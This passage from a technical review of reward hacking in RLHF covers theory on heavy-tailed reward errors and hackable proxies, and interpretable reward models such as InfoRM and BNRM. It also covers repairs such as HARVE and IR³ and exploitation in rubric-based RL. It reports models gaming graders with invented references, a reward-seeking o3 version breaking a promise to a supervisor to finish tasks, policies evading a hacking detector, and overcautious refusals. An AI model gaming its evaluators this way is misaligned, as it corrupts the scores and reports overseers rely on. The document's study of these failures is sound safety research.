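A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in a reward model's score is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence. The average true value of these policies approaches a level no higher than the starting model's.

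The proof rests on how cheaply a policy can add a rare event. Suppose that a policy writes some extreme answer with probability α, and the starting model writes it with a much smaller probability q. The KL divergence is then roughly

KL ≈ α · log(α / q)

Suppose the error has a heavy tail, exceeding any large number t with probability 1/t². A policy that writes an answer with an error above 1,000 once in every 100 answers raises its average score by about 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.09. A policy that writes one with an error above 100,000 once in every 10,000 answers also gains about 10 points, but its KL divergence is only 0.0014. The KL penalty for the same gain therefore shrinks as the errors become rarer and larger. With the Gaussian error from before, an error above 1,000 is so improbable that the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 20,000.

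A reviewer who read 100 random answers from the second policy would have a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. The explanations would look as accurate as before, although nearly all of the gain in the average score came from error.

Heavy tails also change how the error in a single answer's score is spread across features. When a sum of independent heavy-tailed errors is large, one of them usually accounts for most of it. Gaussian errors in ten features add up to a slightly inflated score in which no single number looks strange, whereas with heavy-tailed errors one feature tends to supply almost all the points. With a legible evaluator, a developer could find these extreme cases quickly by sorting answers by their largest single contribution.

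Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, the true value grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed, provided that the true value has no upper bound. They found a similar contrast between light and heavy tails when keeping only answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value rises indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed, but falls back to the average of an unselected answer if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

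They then looked for heavy tails in two ordinary reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 answers from a chat model. On random strings of tokens, the evidence was consistent with light tails but less clear. A search for high-scoring strings also found no extreme scores. A policy that wrote the best string 1% of the time would have gained about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results suggest that the two models have light-tailed errors, but they don't show that policies can safely optimize against the models, because Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

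Gao's results also suggest this. If the errors had been independent and light-tailed, the reference score should have kept rising, but it fell. Dependence could easily arise when answer length is limited, because each sentence written to sound confident replaces one that could have given evidence. Beyond some point, a policy can raise its score further only by giving up true value.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. A rubric whose criteria are either met or unmet has a maximum score, whereas SARM's formula doesn't limit how strongly a feature can activate. Ordinary exploitation is still possible with a bounded reward, because a policy can reach the maximum by appearing to meet every criterion. Researchers have measured ordinary exploitation with rubrics too.

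### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

A developer might hope to avoid these problems with a proxy that leaves some things out but never favors a worse policy over a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when such a proxy is possible. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

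Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy and every policy reached by slightly changing its probabilities. One example is the set of all policies that act with some randomness. On any such set, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A useful proxy that loses any information about the ranking is therefore hackable.

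The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted average, with the policy's probabilities as weights. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | 2 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the answers correctly but can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that always gives the fair answer has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1.5. A policy that gives the good answer 60% of the time and the poor one 40% of the time has 1.2 on both, so it is the better policy but gets the lower proxy score. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy's scores would have to match the true values exactly, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. A benchmark that tests only which of two answers scores higher, as most of RewardBench does, cannot show that the scores match in this way.

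Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because those sets contain open sets too. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Finding a safe proxy by simplifying the true reward is difficult. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot follows a fixed plan, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also fail. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a proxy that gives each room the same reward scores cleaning the attic and bedroom,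 worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen, worth 3.

In this setting, a proxy can safely leave things out only if their total value is no greater than the value of any single thing it keeps. In an even smaller environment with four fixed policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could treat two policies as equal without reversing any other ranking, but a proxy that treated three as equal had to treat all four as equal.

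Evaluators that people can read are often simplifications of this sort. They use ten concepts or a page of criteria, and what a rubric omits can easily matter more in total than its least important criterion. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call the result compression, meaning that very different behaviors receive the same score. For example, an evaluator that checks only the final answer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

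An explanation can leave something out and still be true. If the robot cleans only the attic, the explanation "one point for a clean attic" is correct, and a reader who thinks to look for omissions can see that the kitchen is missing. But if a reward model credits a response with "cites evidence" when the references are invented, the stated reason is false. Better labels can correct that kind of error, but even perfect labels leave the proxy hackable if the list of criteria is incomplete.

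Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if training would never reach either policy or their true values barely differ. In the three-answer example, a policy trained long enough on the proxy would still end up giving the good answer every time. The theorem may also have exceptions for real language models, which cannot represent every possible distribution over answers. It shows that safety isn't guaranteed, but experiments are needed to measure how often hacking occurs.

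### Poor gradients and false robustness

Research on image classifiers suggests that it is also risky to assume the policy won't find the evaluator's errors. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The standard way to find one uses the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the output. Some defenses seemed to stop these searches almost completely.

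*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. These defenses left the classifier's mistakes in place but deprived the search for them of a useful signal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this can happen: a step in the computation has no usable gradient, the defense adds randomness, or a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The 2018 paper developed a way around each kind.

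One sign of the problem is that a search using only the classifier's outputs succeeds where a search using gradients fails. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that this should not happen if the mistakes are really gone, because gradients supply extra information. Researchers came to use a checklist of five such signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defense can pass the checklist even when its apparent robustness comes from obfuscation.

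Legible evaluators tend to have uninformative gradients as a side effect of their design. In SARM, a feature just below the Top-K cutoff stays at zero under any small enough change, so the gradient doesn't show that a slightly larger change would activate it. A yes-or-no verdict on a criterion is worse, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A developer who used gradients to look for high-scoring bad answers might miss them and wrongly conclude that the evaluator was robust.

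Reinforcement learning doesn't need those gradients. GRPO uses the scores of answers the policy has already written and computes gradients only of the policy's own probabilities. Suppose one answer in a group of four passes a yes-or-no criterion by inventing a reference, and the other three fail. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the passing answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The next update makes the invented reference more likely, even though the verdict has no useful gradient.

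A coarse verdict slows the search when all four answers fail, because all four advantages are then zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. An error can stay hidden as long as the policy never produces an answer that exploits it, but sampling more answers or starting from a more capable model can lead it to do so.

Later work on language models concluded that defenses should be tested against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recent defenses against misuse of language models, for most of which almost no successful attacks had originally been reported. It adapted optimization methods, including reinforcement learning and random search, to each defense, and bypassed most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore requires adaptive attacks for its measurements, and tests each defense with a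 search that targets the quantity the defense computes.

Testing a reward model on a benchmark of existing answers is like testing a defense on a fixed set of attacks. The adapted test optimizes against the reward model using only its scores, then checks its explanations on the resulting answers. The comparison with attacks overstates the danger in one respect, because an attacker needs only one success, while a policy has to produce an error often to affect the average score, usually under a KL penalty. A successful attack therefore shows that an error exists, but not that training would find it.

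### Is a readable evaluator easier for the policy to learn?

People can use an evaluator's reasons to find its weaknesses, so a policy might be able to do the same. It has little opportunity to do so in ordinary training, because it receives the evaluator's scores but not its reasons. It may still have information about what the evaluator rewards, because developers sometimes put the criteria in the prompt and its earlier training data may describe common grading methods.

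*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether such knowledge changes a model's behavior. It defines reward-seeking as a model conditioning its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing agent that spun a boat in circles to collect points, exploiting the reward without any concept of what a reward was. Conversely, a model that avoids cheating on a coding task only because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward but behaving as intended.

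A grader and a developer usually want the same thing, which makes reward-seeking hard to observe. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by training copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and a developer that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

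grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

with the developer, or another authority, always preferring the opposite of the grader. A model that ignores both has a gap near zero, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap. Reversing the preferences matters because documents about a coding style could make that style more common for unrelated reasons.

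The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Separately, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points.

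The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

The o3 results show that describing a grader to a trained model can be enough to redirect its behavior, without any new scores. A written rubric also describes a grader, but it lists what the evaluator is supposed to reward and leaves out the evaluator's errors. A policy trained to score highly and shown the criterion "cites evidence" has a reason to cite evidence. To prefer invented references, it also has to learn or guess that nothing checks them. Showing a policy the criteria could therefore speed up both good and bad behavior, and the balance would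 depend on how well the evaluator verifies what it rewards.

Training itself may favor policies that make such guesses. In *Physics of RL*'s toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it can win even if it is very rare at the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers an intuitive reason, which is that training reinforces a widely applicable pattern of thought more often than a narrow one. Researchers can test such arguments using the mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), which measures the pressures that make traits more or less common in reinforcement learning.

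Suppose a policy trains on 100 equally common environments. A trick that works in only one of them, and appears in half of the answers there, appears in 0.5% of all answers. A habit of working out what the grader rewards might appear in 2% of answers in every environment. If the trick and the habit give the same advantage, the Beam formula implies that the habit gains weight four times as fast.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator's errors. If one reward model scores every prompt and its "polite" feature responds to flattery, then flattery raises scores across prompts and training reinforces it. Writing a separate rubric for each prompt makes errors in any one criterion less consistent across prompts, but if one judge model applies all the rubrics, its weaknesses still affect every prompt. A short, fixed list of named features is the easiest kind of evaluator for people to audit, but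 it may also give a policy the most consistent errors to learn.

Højmark and colleagues varied what a model believed about its grader but not how legible the grader was, so their results don't settle whether legibility itself makes exploitation easier. A direct test would train two policies against the same evaluator, show the evaluator's reasons to only one of them, and compare how quickly each policy's proxy score diverges from the reference score.

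## What happens when a policy is trained against a reward model built to be interpretable?

The studies of SARM and concept bottlenecks did not include training a policy. InfoRM and the Bayesian non-negative reward model were each trained with a loss modified to give the model a more orderly internal structure, then used in reinforcement learning. Both take only text as input and stay fixed while the policy trains, so exploitation can occur in these runs but erosion cannot.

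ODIN, an older design from 2024, gave a reward model two output heads and trained them to separate a single bias, length, from quality, according to Miao, Ding and colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). A developer can then train the policy on the quality head alone. This helps only with a bias that someone has already identified. Miao and colleagues wanted a reward model that would drop irrelevant information without anyone having to list what is irrelevant.

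### InfoRM: a price on information

InfoRM puts a noisy channel, called an information bottleneck, between the language model and the score. For each answer, an encoder outputs a mean m and a spread s for every dimension of a compact latent vector. The model draws a random value from each of these distributions, and a small network turns the values into a score. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + w · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

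The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. Each KL term measures how far an answer's latent distribution lies from a fixed Gaussian centered on zero, and w sets the price of that distance. If the fixed Gaussian has a variance of 1, a single dimension costs

½ · (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A dimension with m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer has a penalty of zero and carries no information about the answer. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3. Training therefore keeps a piece of information only if it improves the preference predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

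InfoRM's bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the annotators' choices. But if annotators mostly chose longer answers, length does help, so the bottleneck is likely to keep it. The latent dimensions also have no labels, so they don't explain InfoRM's scores in readable terms. Its structure is useful mainly for detecting unusual answers.

Miao and colleagues measured how unusual an answer is by its Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's answers in the latent space:

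distance = √((z − mean)ᵀ · covariance⁻¹ · (z − mean))

where z is the answer's latent vector, and the mean and covariance come from the starting model's answers. The formula counts distance in units of normal variation. If answers usually vary by 1 in one dimension and by 0.1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, then a shift of 1 gives a distance of 1 in the first dimension and 10 in the second.

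The researchers trained policies from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 marked answers as hacked if they were overly cautious, off target, wordy or repetitive. In the interpretable reward model's latent space, the hacked answers lay far from the starting model's answers, while the trained policies' other answers overlapped with the starting model's. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers did not reliably match the hacked answers.

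This gives developers a warning signal during training. They flag an answer if its distance would be improbable for the starting model (a probability below 1%, for example) and track the share of flagged answers. For policies trained on an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues also transform the latent vectors to make hacked answers stand out and filter the starting model's answers to make them look more Gaussian, so the 1% is not a literal false alarm rate. Developers also can't tell from a flag what is wrong with the answer.

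The experiment had no reference reward model, so GPT-4 also judged quality, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model got markedly worse in the later stages of training. InfoRM prevented this decline on helpfulness prompts but not entirely on harmlessness prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on harmlessness prompts that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

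| Starting model | InfoRM against ordinary | InfoRM against ordinary with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty against ordinary with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6 to 7.6 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6 to 9.5 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 to 5.9 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 69.2 to 6.5 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |

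InfoRM won easily when neither run had a KL penalty. Adding a penalty to the ordinary run removed most of that lead, and for two of the four models InfoRM then lost slightly more often than it won. But on helpfulness prompts InfoRM still led the penalized run widely, winning 62% to 71% of comparisons and losing 9% to 15%.

The last column shows results with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance added to the reward, which put InfoRM ahead for all four models. But this penalty trains the policy against the detector itself, so a low share of flagged answers is weaker evidence that hacking has stopped. The policy may have learned to hack in ways that keep the distance small. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence, though they would miss any fault that also makes GPT-4 prefer an answer.

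### A reward model with no negative points

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, proposed a design closer to SARM. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) computes a sum over 1,024 factors:

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Each θ measures how strongly an answer activates a factor, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. Neither can be negative. The loss has the same form as InfoRM's, a Bradley-Terry loss plus a KL penalty, but here the penalty pulls both θ and Φ toward a distribution that favors small values. Only a few factors should then matter for any one answer, and misleading factors should end up with weights near zero.

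Because nothing in the sum is negative, a bad trait can add nothing to the score but cannot lower it. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 labeled factor 343 "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply". The answer that activates it most strongly (0.97) is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor's weight is 0.0302, so the refusal earns about 0.03 points for being a misfire. A developer who reads this explanation can see that needless refusals earn points before training a policy against the model. Fixing the problem is harder, since the same factor also responds to refusals of harmful requests.

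The labels are less stable than the paper suggests. Duan and colleagues retrained the model with different random seeds, a different base model and different data, and report that seven families of factors reappeared in every setting, but their table has gaps for three of the seven. In one rerun, factor 823 appears under two opposite behaviors, safety refusals and unsafe compliance.

Duan and colleagues then used an 8-billion-parameter BNRM to train two Llama policies of the same size with PPO. Each run made one pass through 20,000 prompts, or about 1,250 batches. There was no reference score during training, so they evaluated the finished policies on eight benchmarks instead. They report average gains over the starting models of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the individual scores in their table average to gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Almost all of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks. One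 is TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the policy went from 33% to 72%. A short run on preferences is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the training probably changed how it presents its answers.

BNRM helped one policy and made little difference to the other. On the same benchmarks, the first policy averaged 75.0 when trained on BNRM and 67.5 when trained on what appears to be the ordinary Skywork reward model, while the second averaged 62.3 and 62.8. In direct comparisons on difficult chat prompts, GPT-4.1 rated the first BNRM policy better than its starting model 50% of the time and worse 22% of the time. Two human experts who read 50 pairs preferred the BNRM policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. These comparisons show that training improved the policy, but they do not show whether an ordinary reward model would have done worse.

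The clearest evidence for BNRM comes from using it to select answers, without training a policy. Duan and colleagues sampled up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, kept the answer that a small reward model scored highest, and rescored these winners with a 7-billion-parameter reference model. Taking the best of 405 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. Among reward models built on Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary one gave its winners the highest proxy scores, but those winners got the lowest reference scores, and the gap grew with the number of answers. BNRM's winners got the highest reference scores. One likely reason is that BNRM's scores depend less on length. On a test set in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the ordinary model.

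None of this shows whether the labels are still accurate. GPT-5 wrote them from answers in RewardBench for a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, not for the 8-billion-parameter reward model used to train the policies. Duan and colleagues do not report checking the labels against the trained policies' answers or the winners of the best-of-405 test. A good reference score cannot replace that check. Suppose the winning answers earned points for "step-by-step instructional writing" because they were numbered lists, even though they contained no instructions. The explanation would be false, but the reference score could still rise because the same answers improved in other ways.

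### Repairs tested without training a policy

An explanation might still be useful if it helped people find and repair a fault after hacking appears. HARVE, causal reward adjustment and IR³ are designed to do this. Each starts from known examples of hacking and uses a statistic to choose what to change, so nobody has to read a label to make the repair. The experiments therefore test whether access to a reward model's internals helps, which is a weaker claim than that readable explanations help.

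*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one. For 784 of them, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good answer about law, policy or compliance to add one specific fault, such as an unsupported authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Attorneys and law students checked the results. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark. Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time on average, but some did far worse on particular faults. One scored the good answer higher in only 21% of the pairs where the hacked answer was missing caveats.

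Their repair edits only the weights w in an ordinary reward model's last step, score = w · h, where h is the final activation vector. For each of the three or four faults that a model handled worst, Liu and colleagues took the training pairs in which it preferred the hacked answer. They averaged the difference between the hacked and the good answer's activations, which gives a direction for that fault. They then changed the weights:

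new w = w − α · (part of w that lies along the fault directions)

If moving one unit along a fault direction adds 0.6 points before the edit, the same move adds nothing after an edit with α = 1 and subtracts 0.9 points with α = 2.5, the value chosen for one model. The edit needs no retraining and used only about 20 training pairs per fault.

The eight models' average accuracy on new pairs with the targeted faults rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% for the better of two fine-tuning methods. These averages come from the paper's main table, and the paper's text reports slightly smaller gains. In the table, accuracy on the other faults fell slightly for three of the eight models, although Liu and colleagues write that it improved for every model.

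The directions were hard to describe. They overlapped with a general direction for polished, elaborate writing, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40. Removing the full directions raised accuracy on the targeted faults by 17 points. Removing only the part that did not overlap with the style direction raised it by 5 points, and removing the style direction alone slightly lowered it.

Liu and colleagues tested HARVE only on stored pairs and acknowledge that they did not train a policy on an edited model. All eight chosen values of α were above 1, so the edited models reward movement in the opposite direction from the faults. On a fixed pair, this helps rank the good answer higher. But a policy can write anything, so it could keep moving in that direction, for example by adding unnecessary caveats.

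In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In one example, such a model gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They attributed such errors to features such as style or step length, which influence the score without affecting correctness. They trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model's activations and compared incorrect steps that had scored highly with all other steps. They suspected features of causing the errors if their average activation differed clearly between the two groups.

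Their correction, known in causal inference as backdoor adjustment, averages over the values that a suspect feature could take:

adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature set to v) · (how often v occurs)

Suppose a feature is present in 20% of steps, and a given step would score 0.95 with it and 0.60 without it. The adjusted score is 0.2 · 0.95 + 0.8 · 0.60 = 0.67, whether or not the step has the feature.

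The method assumes that a suspect feature is unrelated to correctness, but the selection doesn't guarantee this. One group contains only incorrect steps, so a feature that detects mistakes would also differ between the groups, and averaging it away would discard useful information. Still, Song and colleagues found that their adjustment lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the others, while adjusting random features had almost no effect.

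In beam search, a language model proposes several next steps and the reward model decides which partial solutions to continue. Using the adjusted scores in this search raised average accuracy across three language models and two reward models from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. This is a harder test than stored pairs, because the search generates new steps and favors those with high scores. But the language models' weights never changed, so the models could not learn to produce errors that the adjustment misses.

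### IR³: repair followed by renewed training

*IR³* describes a repair that its developers did test by training policies again. It starts from a policy that has already learned to hack, and needs no access to the reward model that trained it. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy satisfies

reward = β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + constant

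where the constant depends only on the prompt. The reward can therefore be inferred from which answers became more common. IR³ trains a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the starting model. Tests with five known reward models gave rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between the reconstructed and the true scores. The lowest was for ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 named ratings.

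A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into feature contributions. To find the suspicious ones, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of known hacking and computes for each feature

index = (mean contribution on hacked examples − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

A feature that usually contributes 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but contributes 0.3 points on hacked examples has an index of 4. A helpfulness feature that usually contributes 1.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and contributes 1.1 points on hacked examples has an index of 0.25. Features count as hacking features if their index is above 2 and they add points on hacked examples.

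For a policy that had learned to write long answers, this procedure selected 22 features. GPT-4o's labels for them fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. GPT-4o wrote the labels from passages in the hacked examples alone, so although they look convincing, they describe only what the features respond to in hacked answers. Other text might activate the same features.

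The developers then trained the hacked policies further with the hacking features' contribution to the reward removed, subtracted as a penalty, or capped. An alternative that takes less compute is to sample 16 answers per prompt and fine-tune the policy on the one with the best penalized score. The first two columns of results come from an experiment with a known reference reward, and the last column comes from policies that had become overcautious.

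| Training | Reference score | Proxy score minus reference score | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| IR³, hacking features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| IR³, hacking features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| IR³, hacking features capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
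| IR³, fine-tuning on selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The penalty did best on all three measures, and refusals of truly harmful requests did not fall (91.2%, up from 89.8%). The repair remained effective under renewed optimization, at least when a KL penalty kept the policy near its hacked starting point. InfoRM also improved the reference score here, which supports Miao and colleagues' results with a measure they did not have.

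These numbers still don't show that the features kept their meaning. The reconstructed reward model stayed fixed, so its features could not change, but training pushed the repaired policy to avoid whatever activated the 22 features. The policy could have stopped padding its answers or found a form of padding that activates none of those features. The higher reference score suggests real improvement overall. Finding out how far each label still applied would require checking the repaired policy's answers for the faults that the labels name and counting how many the features miss, but the paper does not report such a count.

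### Retraining the reward model

Repairing a reward model against known hacks doesn't remove the unknown ones. Iterated RLHF doesn't need a list of hacks, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiments its gains leveled off after about three rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. Each round used new preferences on 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

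The policy's starting point in each round mattered. Restarting from the original model was reliable, but it discarded the progress of earlier rounds and limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the latest policy, or from a mixture of old and new weights, often failed to undo early overoptimization. IR³'s repairs started from hacked policies and still reduced the hacking, perhaps because they penalized specific features instead of relying on a generally better reward model, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

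This procedure trains each round's reward model from the same checkpoint with a new, randomly initialized output layer, so a legible reward model's labels would quickly stop fitting. In Duan and colleagues' work, safety refusals activated factor 343 in the main run but factors 205, 823 and 917 in a rerun. If factors changed like this between rounds, labels copied by number would be wrong even if the new reward model were better in every other way.

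Combining old and new reward models could make this worse. Wolf and colleagues tested one option that averages the weights of all the reward models so far. If factor 343 means "refusal" in one model and "numbered list" in the next, the average has no clear meaning. Keeping the models separate and averaging their scores avoids this, but each round then adds another set of labels for people to check. The fourth round takes as much relabeling as the second but improves the reference score much less.

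## Do rubrics stay accurate when a policy is trained to satisfy them?

A rubric states its reasons in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to work out what a feature responds to. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judge model's verdicts on the criteria into a reward:

score = [Σ w · g over positive criteria + Σ |w| · (1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w|

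Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as true of the answer and 0 otherwise. Negative criteria describe faults, so an answer earns their points by avoiding them. Suppose a medical rubric assigns a weight of 5 to naming two warning signs, 3 to advising a visit to a doctor, and −2 to inventing a statistic. An answer that names the signs, omits the advice and invents no statistic scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

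Each verdict is a claim about the answer that anyone can check by reading the answer. If the judge credits the answer with advice it doesn't contain, the verdict is false and the score rises to 1.0. A better judge can correct that error, but not an incomplete rubric, which would still give full marks to an answer that truly meets all three criteria and also recommends a dangerous dose.

Most of the experiments below use a fixed rubric and a fixed judge that reads only text, so they can show exploitation but not erosion.

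### How many of the new credits are false?

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train an open model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, and the reference score counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Because the panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics, any gap between the training score and the reference score comes from the judging.

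To see what training was teaching the policy, they looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three panel members / weight of all new credits

If ten equally weighted criteria gain credit and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the false-credit rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as false only if every panel member rejects it.

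| Run | Judge's agreement with panel before training | False credits before training, as share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

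The last two columns have different denominators, since one is a share of all verdicts and the other is a share of new credits. The starting model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight, so false credits that make up 4.8% of all verdicts are a little under a fifth of the credits. The strong judge's exploitation rate in medicine is therefore roughly what its ordinary errors would produce. The weak judge also began near its ordinary error rate in medicine, but by the end about two thirds of its new credits were false. Part of that rise may have come from real improvements becoming rarer, which would raise the false share even if the number of false credits stayed the same.

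The reference score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while its training score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose in the same way for more capable policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

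The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on other answers and found macro-F1 scores of about 80 out of 100, similar to the agreement between human graders. A policy might also learn to fool the reference judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges did this, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark.

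### What the judges get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each false credit, 53,447 in all, and sorted the descriptions into three groups:

| What the judge accepted | Share of false credits |
|---|---|
| Part of a criterion with several requirements | 36.0% |
| Something the answer only implied, or a claim without the required support | 34.6% |
| A related idea or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim | 29.4% |

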